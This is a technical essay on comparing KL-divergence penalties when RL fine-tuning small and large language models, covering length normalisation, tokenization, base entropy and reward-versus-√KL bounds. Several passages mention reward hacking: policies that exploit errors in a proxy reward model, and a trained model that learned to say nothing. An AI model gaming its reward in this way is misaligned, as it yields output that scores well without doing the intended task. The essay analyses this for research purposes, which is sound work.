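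GRPO's averaging gives each token in a short response more weight, which can affect how long responses become. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct answers therefore push a model to write less and wrong answers push it to write more. A small model usually gets more answers wrong, so the same code could lengthen S's responses and shorten L's. The paper predicts only a modest effect in GRPO and a stronger one in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole response.

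Pooling doesn't remove the problem. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that pooling shifts the balance between correct and incorrect responses whenever their average lengths differ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes two runs that differed only in the line of code that does the averaging, where one drifted towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones. A third option is to divide every response by the same constant, such as the maximum permitted length, so that a nat carries the same penalty in every response. *ENIGMA* (2025) used this option. Its software library sets β to zero by default, so a lab that relies on the defaults trains without a KL penalty.

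Tang and Munos found more basic problems in how software applies the penalty. A popular method penalises each token only for the next-token KL at its own position, leaving out the token's effect on KL at later positions. In the two-token example, writing A leads to another 0.693 nats at the next position, but the penalty on A doesn't include them. Longer responses have more later positions, so the method may leave out more of their KL.

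They also show that training code can compute the wrong gradient for the KL penalty. If the code differentiates the plain log ratio, the penalty's average effect is zero at any value of β. If it differentiates a common lower-variance estimate, the penalty acts on the KL with the two distributions swapped. Tang and Munos warn that such errors may affect two open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and that GRPO's published pseudocode has the same flaw. Two labs can therefore use the same β and averaging but apply different penalties.

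### Tokens, characters and bytes

The trained policy starts as a copy of its base, so the two always share a tokenizer and their KL is well defined. Tokenization becomes a problem when a lab compares that KL with another model's. Suppose one of S's responses is 1,000 characters long, which is 200 tokens with S's tokenizer and 250 with another. A total KL of 8 nats is then 0.040 nats per token with S's tokenizer and 0.032 with the other, but 0.008 nats per character with both.

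Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that a text's token count depends on the tokenizer but its byte count doesn't. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* recommends KL per token for models that share a tokenizer and KL per byte for models that don't. In its example, a KL of 1,000 nats over texts averaging 972.3 bytes is 1.028 nats per byte, or 1.484 bits per byte. An unaccented English letter takes one byte in the usual encoding, but most Chinese characters take three, so a lab that works in several languages needs to specify whether its KL figures are per character or per byte.

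Schaeffer and Koyejo also warn that dividing by bytes doesn't make every measure independent of the tokenizer. They tested bits per byte, a common score for how well a model predicts text, on untrained models that gave every token equal probability. On English web text, the model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. KL from the base policy doesn't have this particular problem, because a policy that hasn't changed has a KL of zero whatever its vocabulary.

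Two figures in the same unit may still measure different things. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte between base models and their fine-tuned versions. S's 8 nats over 1,000 characters of English is only about 0.012 bits per byte. But Kishino and colleagues estimated KL on a fixed collection of texts instead of the trained model's own responses, so S's lower figure doesn't show that its training changed the model unusually little.

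Comparisons within a model family often avoid the tokenizer problem. According to *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026), the 9B and 35B versions of Qwen3.5 share a tokenizer, as do the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026), Dong and Qin used a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model and 1.7B and 8B Qwen3 models, which all share one vocabulary. Other families may use different tokenizers at different sizes, but a lab can easily check by running a few texts through both tokenizers.

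The number of characters per token depends on the text as well as the tokenizer. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, documents ranged from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token, while the Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 tokenizers differed only slightly. If S answers in plain prose and L answers with formulas and code, comparing their KL per token can give a different result from comparing it per character, even though they use the same tokenizer.

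### One text, several token sequences

KL over tokens can exceed KL over text, because a model can often produce the same text from different token sequences. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, "The" is a single token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. Suppose the base policy writes "The" as one token 99.9% of the time and as two tokens otherwise, and training makes it always use two. The KL over tokens is 6.9 nats, although the text is the same. Counting both spellings as one outcome never raises KL, so KL over tokens is always at least as large as KL over text. The two are equal if each text has only one token sequence.

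Nobody can calculate the exact difference for long texts. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that adding up a text's probability over all its token sequences is computationally intractable in general, but finds that the standard sequence usually has most of the probability. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ignoring the other sequences usually changes a text's log-likelihood by no more than 0.5%, but by more for text with long, complex words.

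At 0.9 nats per token, one of S's responses has a surprise of about 180 nats, so an error of half a percent is about 0.9 nats, or a ninth of an 8-nat budget. But the error shifts the policy's and the base's log-likelihoods in the same direction, so much of it should cancel in the log ratio. The remainder is probably too small to change a comparison between 8 nats and 12, but it could matter to a lab that claims to have matched two models to within a few tenths of a nat.

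Dong and Qin checked how often models produce non-standard token sequences. They sampled responses from four models, converted them to text and tokenized the text again. Up to 5.2% of responses came back with different tokens, but at most 0.08% of tokens differed in any setting. The 5.2% rate came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school mathematics problems. The two larger Qwen models and an 8B Llama stayed below 0.4%. One small model isn't enough to show that size affects the rate, especially since it belongs to an older generation. Labs can avoid the issue by computing KL on the tokens the policy sampled instead of re-tokenizing the text.

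A different tokenizer can also change what a model learns, and no choice of unit will correct for that. Dong and Qin prove this for a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables. For example, the possible texts might be aa, ab, ba and bb, with an update that makes ab more likely. If each text is a single token, the update generally changes the odds between ba and bb. If each letter is a token, the update changes only the probabilities for the first letter and for the letter that follows an initial a, so the odds between ba and bb stay the same. Except in special cases, no reweighting of the updates makes the two results agree.

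The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the paper's experiments suggest the same conclusion. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, splitting about one token in 25 into two pieces, with the text unchanged, changed a training update 0.56 times as much as replacing the whole batch of responses did. The effect showed no trend with size across the three Qwen models. Such splits are far rarer in ordinary training, and each batch contained only eight responses. Still, two models that start with identical probabilities for every text and train on the same examples can end up with different policies only because they tokenize the text differently.

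The most useful figures for comparing models of different sizes are nats per response and nats per character or byte, reported with the average response length in tokens and characters. The figure per response limits how far the probability of any behaviour can have moved. The figure per character allows comparison between texts of different lengths and between tokenizers. If S and L both average five characters per token, a total of 8 nats is 0.0080 nats per character for S and 0.0053 for L. To match S per character, a lab has to allow L 12 nats per response, which loosens the bound on rare behaviours.

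## Correcting for the entropy of the base model

Matching KL per character gives L the larger budget, even though L's base policy is more confident (0.5 nats of entropy per token, against 0.9 for S). Confidence affects how much KL a change adds, so a lab may want to correct for it as well. This is harder than correcting for length, because confidence makes some changes add less KL and others add more.

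### Loss and entropy at different sizes

A language model's loss is the average negative log probability it assigns to each token of human-written text. This loss is the sum of the entropy of human text, which no model can reduce, and the KL divergence between the distribution of human text and the model's distribution. Larger models usually have a lower loss because they can learn rarer patterns, which reduces the KL divergence.

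A model's entropy is its average loss on text it generates, and it can rise when the model's loss on human text falls. Suppose people write "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30%. A model that gives "big" 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33 nats and a loss of 0.76. A better model, which matches the human 70%, has a lower loss of 0.61 but nearly twice the entropy, also 0.61.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared entropy with loss in four model families, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models, before any fine-tuning, continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. Their entropy was higher than their loss, and the gap grew as the text went on, because a model that writes an odd token must then continue from it. In the fitted trend, a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the gap by only about 11% in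 prose but halves it in code. So for pretrained models writing prose, entropy should fall with size roughly as loss does.

Fine-tuning can upset this pattern. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text. In some families, but not all, the larger models lost more entropy than the smaller ones. Llama 3's gap appeared to widen, but the researchers suspect a problem with its tokenizer settings caused this.

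Reinforcement learning usually starts from a fine-tuned model, so that model's entropy is the one to measure. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested Llama 3 and 3.1 models on science and mathematics questions. They report a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, which is e raised to the power of the entropy per token. Converted back to nats per token, their figures are approximately:

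| Version | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The 70B models are slightly more confident in the first two rows and no different in the third. These gaps are far smaller than the one between S and L, partly because Yang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier) and discarded the least likely tokens, which lowers every figure. At a temperature of 1, fine-tuning typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five and affected it much more than size did.

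The effect of fine-tuning can differ between sizes. In Yang and colleagues' story-writing test, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42% but that of the 13B model by only 15%, which correspond to drops in entropy of roughly 0.55 and 0.16 nats per token. Differences that large could easily reverse which of two models has the higher entropy. Entropy also doesn't follow a simple trend with size among Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers, where the 4.5B model had the highest. *Video Reasoning without Training* (2025) found lower entropy in a 7B Qwen model than in a smaller one, but it warns against comparing entropies between models with different tokenizers.

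The text used for the measurement can affect the measured entropy more than the model does. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured Llama 3.1 70B's entropy at each token after instruction tuning. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat responses and 1.74 on web pages. The paper also tested instruction-tuned models of several sizes on answers that other models had written to the same questions. Models of about 2B parameters were no more confident on their own answers than on other models', but at 70B they were more confident on their own by 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. A lab that measured both sizes on one shared set of answers would therefore overstate the larger model's entropy, but not the smaller one's. The lab should measure each base policy on that policy's own responses, with the prompts, chat format and temperature it will use in training.

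### Small changes to a confident model

For small changes, KL has a simple approximation. Let Δ be the change in a response's log-probability, so that the trained policy's probability is the base probability times e^Δ. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so e^Δ must average 1 over the base policy's responses. When Δ is small, e^Δ is about 1 + Δ + Δ²/2, which means that the average of Δ is about minus half the average of Δ². KL is the base policy's average of e^Δ × Δ, or about the average of Δ plus the average of Δ². Putting the two together gives

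KL ≈ ½ × average of Δ² ≈ ½ × variance of Δ

where the variance is over the base policy's responses. The last step works because the average of Δ is too small to matter once squared.

When a network chooses between two options, it gives each one a raw score, called a logit. Adding 1 to an option's logit multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.72. For a small addition ε, the variance of Δ is about ε² × p(1 − p), where p is the option's base probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0475 when one option has a probability of 95%. The same small addition therefore adds about five times as much KL when the base model is at even odds as when it gives one option 95%.

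Adding 1 to an option's logit is too large a change for the approximation to be accurate, but the exact figures show the same pattern. If the option starts at 50%, the addition raises its probability to 73% and the KL divergence by 0.111 nats. If it starts at 95%, the addition raises its probability to 98% and the KL divergence by only 0.013 nats. A KL limit therefore allows a larger addition to the favoured option's logit when the model is already confident. Whether that makes the limit looser depends on how change is measured, because the same addition also changed the confident model's behaviour less, by 3 percentage points instead of 23.

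### Overturning a confident choice

The comparison reverses when training rewards the option that has a low probability under the confident model. Raising that option's probability to 90% requires a KL divergence of 0.37 nats if it starts at 50%, but 2.38 nats if it starts at 5%.

| Change | Base gives 50% and 50% | Base gives 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the first option's logit | 0.111 nats | 0.013 nats |
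| Always choose the first option | 0.69 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Choose the second option 90% of the time | 0.37 nats | 2.38 nats |
| Always choose the second option | 0.69 nats | 3.00 nats |

The right-hand column describes a single base policy with an entropy of 0.20 nats. Making it always choose one option takes a KL divergence of 0.05 or 3.00 nats, depending on which option the reward favours, so the divergence can differ sixtyfold for the same base entropy.

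So a lab can't tell from entropies of 0.9 and 0.5 nats per token whether a KL limit of 8 nats constrains S or L more tightly. The limit will usually be looser for L if the reward mostly favours what L already tends to do, but it will be tighter if training has to reverse L's confident habits. Both can happen in one run, for example when the reward favours correct answers, which L already tends to give, and an unusual format, which it doesn't tend to use. The lab also needs to know how closely the reward matches what the base policy already tends to do, and the reward spread provides part of that information.

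### The KL of a complete collapse

In the most extreme case, a policy gives the same response every time. Its KL is then ln(1/p), where p is the base probability of that response. This is the minimum KL needed to make any event with base probability p certain. It is also the response's surprisal under the base policy, so its average over responses sampled from the base policy is the base entropy. That entropy is 200 × 0.9 = 180 nats for S and 300 × 0.5 = 150 nats for L, so a KL of 8 nats is 4.4% of the base entropy for S and 5.3% for L.

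These percentages are roughly the share of tokens that the budget can force. Forcing a policy to write one particular typical token takes about 0.9 nats in S and 0.5 in L, so 8 nats can force about 9 of S's 200 tokens and 16 of L's 300. By this measure, the same budget is slightly looser for L.

The ratio of KL to base entropy is attractive for comparing models because it has no unit. Both quantities are sums over the response, so dividing both by the number of tokens, characters or bytes leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio therefore avoids much of the trouble with length and tokenization, although a policy that learns to write longer responses can still add KL that the base entropy doesn't reflect.

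To match S's 4.4%, L would need a budget of 6.7 nats. Matching per character gave L a budget of 12 nats, so two reasonable corrections move L's budget in opposite directions from the original 8. There is no single correct budget that one of them estimates better. The ratio measures how much of the base policy's variety the KL could remove, and for several reasons it is a poor measure of anything else.

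One reason is that policies often collapse onto responses that are not typical. If the base policy gives a stock refusal once in 100 responses, giving it every time takes a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats, or 2.6% of S's entropy. In a real case from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, the teacher learned to say nothing, which is short and takes little KL divergence.

Most of the entropy in a long response also comes from its wording, while the lab may care only about the final answer. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses to each of a set of mathematics problems and calculated the entropy of the final answers alone. This entropy averaged 1.30 nats for a 1.5B model before reinforcement learning. Making the model always give one of its usual answers would therefore take a KL of about 1.30 nats on average, provided that the responses leading to that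 answer kept their relative probabilities. If S's answers to a problem varied this much, a KL of less than 1% of S's base entropy could make them all identical.

Irrelevant variety also distorts the ratio. If S ended every response with a random ten-digit number, its base entropy would rise by 23 nats. A cap of 4.4% would then allow another nat of KL, which training could use to change something important. Longer responses may have a similar effect. *PEAR* (2025) finds that reasoning models with more entropy per token also tend to write more tokens, and both raise their total entropy. A fixed ratio would give the wordiest model the largest KL budget.

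The ratio stops working as a measure of collapse when the base policy has almost no entropy left. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 300-token response has only 6 nats of entropy, so a KL of 8 nats would be 133% of it. KL can exceed base entropy whenever the policy learns to write text that was unlikely under the base policy.

Even an accurate ratio depends on the temperature at which the lab samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a 7B Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning had an entropy of 0.22 on contest problems at a temperature of 0.6, and about 0.47 at 0.9. If further training started from such a model, this change in temperature alone would more than halve the ratio.

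The ratio is still useful for judging how much general narrowing a KL budget could allow, especially when comparing models with different tokenizers. For a particular behaviour, it is better to divide the KL by ln(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of that behaviour.

### Weighting the penalty by confidence

Some researchers weight the KL penalty according to how confident the base model was. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) tried this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits and write out its working in a fixed format, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

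Most of the working looks the same for short and long sums. The mistakes come at a few points where the model has to copy a digit that the shorter sums never had. For example, a model trained on three-digit numbers might leave out a digit when it copies a four-digit one. Vassoyan and colleagues call the tokens at these points critical tokens. Whenever the model got one wrong, the final answer was wrong too. The model's predictions were also much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

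An ordinary KL penalty is badly suited to this situation. Where the base model is undecided, a push towards the right token adds a relatively large amount of KL, so the penalty resists it most strongly at exactly the points where the model needs to change. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied each token's log ratio by a weight:

weight = (1 − H / H_max)^k

H is the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, and H_max is the entropy if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. The weight is 1 where the base model is certain and falls towards 0 as its uncertainty grows.

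In the main experiment, the researchers took a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits and trained it further with reinforcement learning on eight-digit sums, with k set to 150. The weighted penalty produced clearly higher accuracy than the ordinary one. With the weighted penalty, the probability of the correct choice at two critical tokens rose steadily and stayed high, whereas with the ordinary penalty it often fell back to where it had started. In a further test, values of k from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the ordinary penalty, though with wide error margins. Performance dropped sharply when k was 10,000.

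An exponent of 150 makes the weight drop sharply when the model is even slightly uncertain. With a vocabulary of 20 characters, if the model splits its probability 95% to 5% between two options, the weight is about 0.00003 and the penalty almost vanishes. If the split is 99.99% to 0.01%, the weight is 0.95. Such a high exponent worked because the model was almost perfectly certain everywhere except at the critical tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues expect other tasks to need different values.

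Vassoyan and colleagues used one small model on one task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weighting would make constraints more comparable across sizes, and there are reasons to doubt it. L is more confident than S, so the weighting would remove less of its penalty, and the same coefficient would restrain it more. The weight also depends on vocabulary size. Increasing the vocabulary from 20 tokens to 150,000 raises the weight for the same 95% choice more than 2,000-fold, to 0.08. And the method keeps the full penalty where the base model is confidently wrong, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

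The weighted total is no longer a KL divergence, so it doesn't limit how far the probability of a behaviour can rise. A policy could make ten 50/50 choices deterministic, adding 6.9 nats of ordinary KL, while the weighted total barely changed. A lab that trains with such a penalty still has to measure ordinary KL to compare models.

### Entropy loss during training

Base entropy describes only the starting point, and reinforcement learning often reduces it. The link with KL is exact:

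KL = (average surprise of the trained policy's responses under the base policy) − (the trained policy's entropy)

If the trained policy's responses have the same average surprisal under the base policy as the base policy's own responses, the first term equals the base entropy, and every nat of KL is a nat of lost entropy. At 8 nats of KL, S's entropy would fall from 180 nats to 172 and L's from 150 to 142. But a policy can lose entropy faster than it gains KL by concentrating on responses that were already likely. Raising an option's probability from 95% to 100% removes 0.20 nats of entropy and adds only 0.05 nats of KL. A confident model can therefore lose much of its remaining variety while its KL stays small.

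Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied this loss in eleven models from four families, trained with no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains, as Cui and colleagues report. They fit the relation between performance R and entropy H with

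R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants. On this formula, performance can rise by at most a × (e^H − 1) before entropy runs out. That is 1.46a from S's 0.9 nats per token but 0.65a from L's 0.5, so if a were the same for both, S would have more than twice as much left to gain.

The formula probably describes one way of training better than it describes models in general. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that performance can keep improving without any loss of entropy. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats in a 1.5B model and from 0.18 to 0.29 in a 32B model, and both became more accurate. But their final answers became less varied, with answer entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66 nats in the smaller model and from 1.61 to 0.61 in the larger. Three other trained models, including two at 7B, lost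 both token and answer entropy. The models had different starting points and training recipes, so the differences can't be attributed to size.

The way reinforcement learning reduces entropy gives some reason to expect the loss to depend on model size. Training raises the probability of tokens in successful responses, and if those tokens were already likely, the distribution narrows. *UloRL* (2025) tested this by excluding from training the tokens in correct responses that the model already predicted with high confidence. Entropy then rose instead of falling. Larger models are usually right more often. If they are also more confident, more of their training would go into such tokens, and their distributions might narrow faster.

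There is only indirect evidence that it does. Cui and colleagues designed two methods to preserve entropy, one of which applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* page, part of the documentation for an open-source training library, their approach beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% in a 7B model and 6.4% in a 32B model. Losing entropy may have hurt the larger model more, or that model may have had more ability for better training to bring out, and results from two sizes can't separate these explanations.

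Narrowing can also continue after training has stopped being useful. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7B model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its success rate on two harder tests barely changed with one attempt per problem (37.3% to 37.7%), but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts, because the model was finding fewer different solutions. If a larger model masters its training problems sooner, a run of the same length would give it more time to narrow, though the experiment covered only one size.

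## Checking the relation between reward and the square root of KL

Length and base entropy describe a model before training. A lab can also compare two models by how much reward each gains as its KL rises, usually by plotting reward against the square root of KL. If the lines for S and L were parallel, the same increase in KL from the same starting point would bring the same gain in reward at both sizes, and the same KL budget would constrain both models equally by at least one measure. Bai and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that this can happen.

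### Near-straight lines at seven sizes

Bai and colleagues tested how far they could trust their reward models. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. If a policy exploited errors peculiar to the first model, its score from the second would drop below its score from the first. They used policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one version they trained every policy against the same 52B reward model, and in the other they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size.

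The two scores agreed early on and diverged later, in one case after about 150,000 training samples. For much of training, the reward rose almost linearly with √KL. When all the policies shared the same reward models for both training and scoring, their lines were also roughly parallel. KL typically stayed below 100 nats (√KL below 10).

The evidence is weakest for the small models. Nearly all the human comparisons were between responses from 52B models, so the small models' responses were unlike the ones the reward models were trained on. Bai and colleagues think this is why the smaller policies were unstable, and they stopped some runs early. The pattern was also less clean when each policy had a reward model of its own size. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52B reward model.

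Bai and colleagues offer three conjectures. First, if the lines really are parallel, a lab could estimate a large model's score after training without training it. The lab would train a small model, measure its √KL slope (the reward gained per unit of √KL), and add the predicted gain to the large model's starting score. Second, the line might be an upper limit on the reward a policy can reach at a given KL. Third, training might make existing kinds of response more common along the straight part of the curve, with new skills appearing only once the curve leaves the line.

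### Why reward rises with a square root

Their explanation starts from small changes to the policy, for which KL is about half the variance of Δ, the change in a response's log-probability. Doubling every Δ therefore quadruples the KL but only doubles the gain in reward, which is proportional to Δ. So the gain is proportional to √KL. This would not hold if the base policy were already at a peak of the reward, where no small change helps, but nobody has yet trained the base policy for this reward.

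The same reasoning shows what sets the slope. To a first approximation, the gain in reward is the covariance between reward and Δ over the base policy's responses. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the reward is σ, the reward spread, and the standard deviation of Δ is √(2 KL), so

gain ≈ ρ × σ × √(2 KL)

where ρ is the correlation between a response's reward and the change in its log-probability. If training raises the log-probability of each response exactly in line with its reward, ρ is 1. If much of the change has nothing to do with reward, such as a new habit of phrasing, ρ is lower and the slope is too. This is the wasted KL that Gao and colleagues warned about, expressed as a number.

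Two models therefore have parallel lines if ρ × σ is the same for both. S has a reward spread of 1.0 and L has one of 0.6, so their lines would be parallel if ρ were 0.6 for S and 1 for L. A lab that saw those lines could easily conclude that the two models were alike, even though S had more reward to gain and more of its KL did not raise reward.

This explanation can hold even at 8 nats, a factor of about 3,000 for a typical response, because a large change to a whole response can consist of many small changes to its tokens. Suppose a response is a series of 200 independent choices between a good word and a bad one, at even odds. Each good word adds 0.141 to the reward, so the reward spread is 1.0. If training raises the share of good words from 50% to 64%, each choice adds only 0.040 nats, but the total KL is 7.9 nats. The reward rises by 3.96, and the formula with ρ at 1 predicts 3.99.

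The formula is less accurate for larger changes. A policy that always chose the good word would have a KL of 139 nats and a gain of 14.1, whereas the formula predicts 16.7. The gain grows more slowly than the formula predicts because the policy runs out of bad words to replace.

### The Gaussian case

When the base policy's rewards follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the square-root relation is exact at any KL. The policy that gains the most reward for its KL is the one from the two-response example: multiply each response's base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescale. Let μ be the average base reward. Before training, the probability of a reward r is proportional to

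exp( −(r − μ)² / 2σ² )

Multiplying by e^(r/β) and completing the square gives

exp( −(r − μ − σ²/β)² / 2σ² )

up to a constant. This is the same bell curve moved to the right by σ²/β, so

gain = σ²/β

For the KL, the log ratio of a response with reward r is r/β minus the logarithm of the rescaling factor, which for a Gaussian is μ/β + σ²/(2β²). The trained policy's average reward is μ + σ²/β. Averaging the log ratio over its responses therefore gives

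KL = (μ + σ²/β)/β − μ/β − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β from the two results leaves

gain = σ × √(2 KL)

For S and L, assuming Gaussian rewards and this ideal policy, the formula gives these gains:

| KL (nats) | Gain in standard deviations | Gain for S | Gain for L | Base responses that beat the new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1 in 44 |
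| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 32 | 8 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion |

At 8 nats, S gains 4.0 in reward and L gains 2.4, but both have moved four of their own standard deviations. In both cases, the base policy would beat the average response after training only once in 32,000 attempts. √KL therefore measures how far a model has moved relative to the spread of its base policy's rewards, and the reward gained at a given KL depends on how wide that spread is.

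This matters for the shortcut that Bai and colleagues proposed. A lab that measured S's gain of 4.0 at 8 nats and applied it to L would overestimate L's gain by two-thirds. If the reward is a preference score of the kind Stiennon and colleagues used, the lab would expect people to prefer L's trained responses to its old ones 98% of the time, when the correct figure is 92%. For ideal policies with Gaussian rewards, the two models' lines are parallel only if their reward spreads are equal. If the lab knows both spreads, it can correct for a difference by multiplying S's slope by the ratio of L's spread to S's, here 0.6/1.0. For real policies, it must also assume that ρ is the same for both models.

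To get as much reward gain from L as S achieves at 8 nats, a lab would have to allow L 22 nats. Whether it should depends on why L's spread is smaller. If L's responses are all fairly good, there may be little left to gain, and 22 nats would be a very large change just to match S's gain.

When there are many prompts, σ must measure the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. If one β applies to every prompt, the formula still holds when the spread differs between prompts, with σ² equal to the average within-prompt variance. Differences in average reward between prompts don't count, because a policy can't choose its prompts. Using the standard deviation of all scores pooled across prompts therefore overestimates the slope, perhaps badly if the prompts vary a lot in difficulty.

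The rewards for S and L also have to be in the same units, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies σ and the slope by 10 without changing the responses. If a lab divides each model's rewards by that model's own σ before plotting, the ideal lines for S and L will be parallel even if the original spreads differed.

### An upper limit on the gain

The guess that the line is an upper limit turns out to be right, provided that very high rewards are rare enough under the base policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for Gaussian rewards. It rests on an inequality that holds for any policy and any function f of the response:

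policy's average of f ≤ KL + ln( base policy's average of e^f )

Multiplying the base probabilities by e^f and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a third distribution. The KL of the policy from that distribution equals the right-hand side minus the left, and KL is never negative, so the inequality holds.

Now let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The policy's average of f is then t times the gain. For Gaussian rewards, the logarithm on the right is t²σ²/2. Writing K for the KL and dividing by t gives

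gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so the smallest value of the right-hand side is also a valid limit. For S at 8 nats, t = 1 gives a limit of 8.5 and t = 8 gives 5, while t = 4 gives 4.0, which is the lowest possible. In general the best choice is t = √(2K)/σ, and the result is

gain ≤ σ × √(2K)

The proof doesn't involve the training method or the size of the model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same limit for a wider class of rewards, called sub-Gaussian, whose extreme values are roughly no more common than under some Gaussian. Mroueh stresses that only a base policy with a different distribution of rewards can break this limit, not a better algorithm.

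Best-of-n sampling comes close to the limit. With n at 8,100, which gives a KL of 8 nats, the best of S's responses would have an average reward about 3.8 above the mean, compared with a limit of 4.0. Reinforcement learning usually falls much further short. Gao and colleagues found that it needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. They also found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward a policy reached at a given KL. The slope therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the model, so comparing two sizes requires using the same recipe for both.

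The σ in the limit is not always the standard deviation of the reward. With 1 nat of KL, L's success rate on the hard problem can rise from 1% to 36%, a gain of 0.35 if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The standard deviation of L's reward is only 0.0995, which would put the limit at 0.14. That limit is too low because it treats a rare success as the tail of a narrow bell curve. For any reward between 0 and 1, a σ of 0.5 gives a valid limit, here 0.71, but it is loose and is the same for S and L, so it can't show how they differ. For pass/fail rewards, the base success rate is a better guide than the √KL slope.

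Aouad and colleagues trace the square root back to Russo and Zou's *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), which studies analysts who look through many results and report the most striking one. In one example, an analyst tests 2,000 genes for a correlation with weight loss and reports the strongest. Some of that strength is luck, so the correlation will probably be weaker if someone repeats the study. Russo and Zou prove that the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2I), where σ describes the noise in each estimate and I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates. Mutual information measures, in nats, how strongly the choice depends on the data. With 2,000 candidates, it can't exceed ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, so the average exaggeration is at most 3.9 times σ.

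Choosing a response for its high reward is mathematically much the same as choosing a gene for its high correlation, with KL in place of mutual information. The two literatures also share a formula for selecting several winners. When an analyst averages the top m₀ of m estimates, the limit is σ√(2 ln(m/m₀)). Bai and colleagues point out that the same square-root pattern appears in Stiennon and colleagues' plot of the average reward of the best k of N summaries against ln(N/k).

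### Experiments with reward models of three sizes

The main result in Aouad and colleagues concerns the amount of human feedback. Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. A policy can then gain only by choosing among responses that appeared in the comparisons. With M comparisons, at most 2M responses appear. If a fraction p of all possible responses suits a given prompt, the limit on the gain in gold reward is

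gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM) )

For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the second term is 6.4 nats. A KL budget above that can't increase the possible gain. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, so 6.4 nats isn't a recommended budget. But the best budget may depend on the feedback as well as the policy. Aouad and colleagues advise raising the budget in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

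To test this, they used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, used each proxy to pick the best of n responses, and recorded the highest average gold reward across all n. The KL is 8 nats at the largest n.

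The peak reward rose with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts. Picking the best of n and reweighting responses by e^(reward/β) gave almost the same fits. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for reweighting with error-free comparisons.

| Proxy reward model | √(ln M) | ln M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 4B | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

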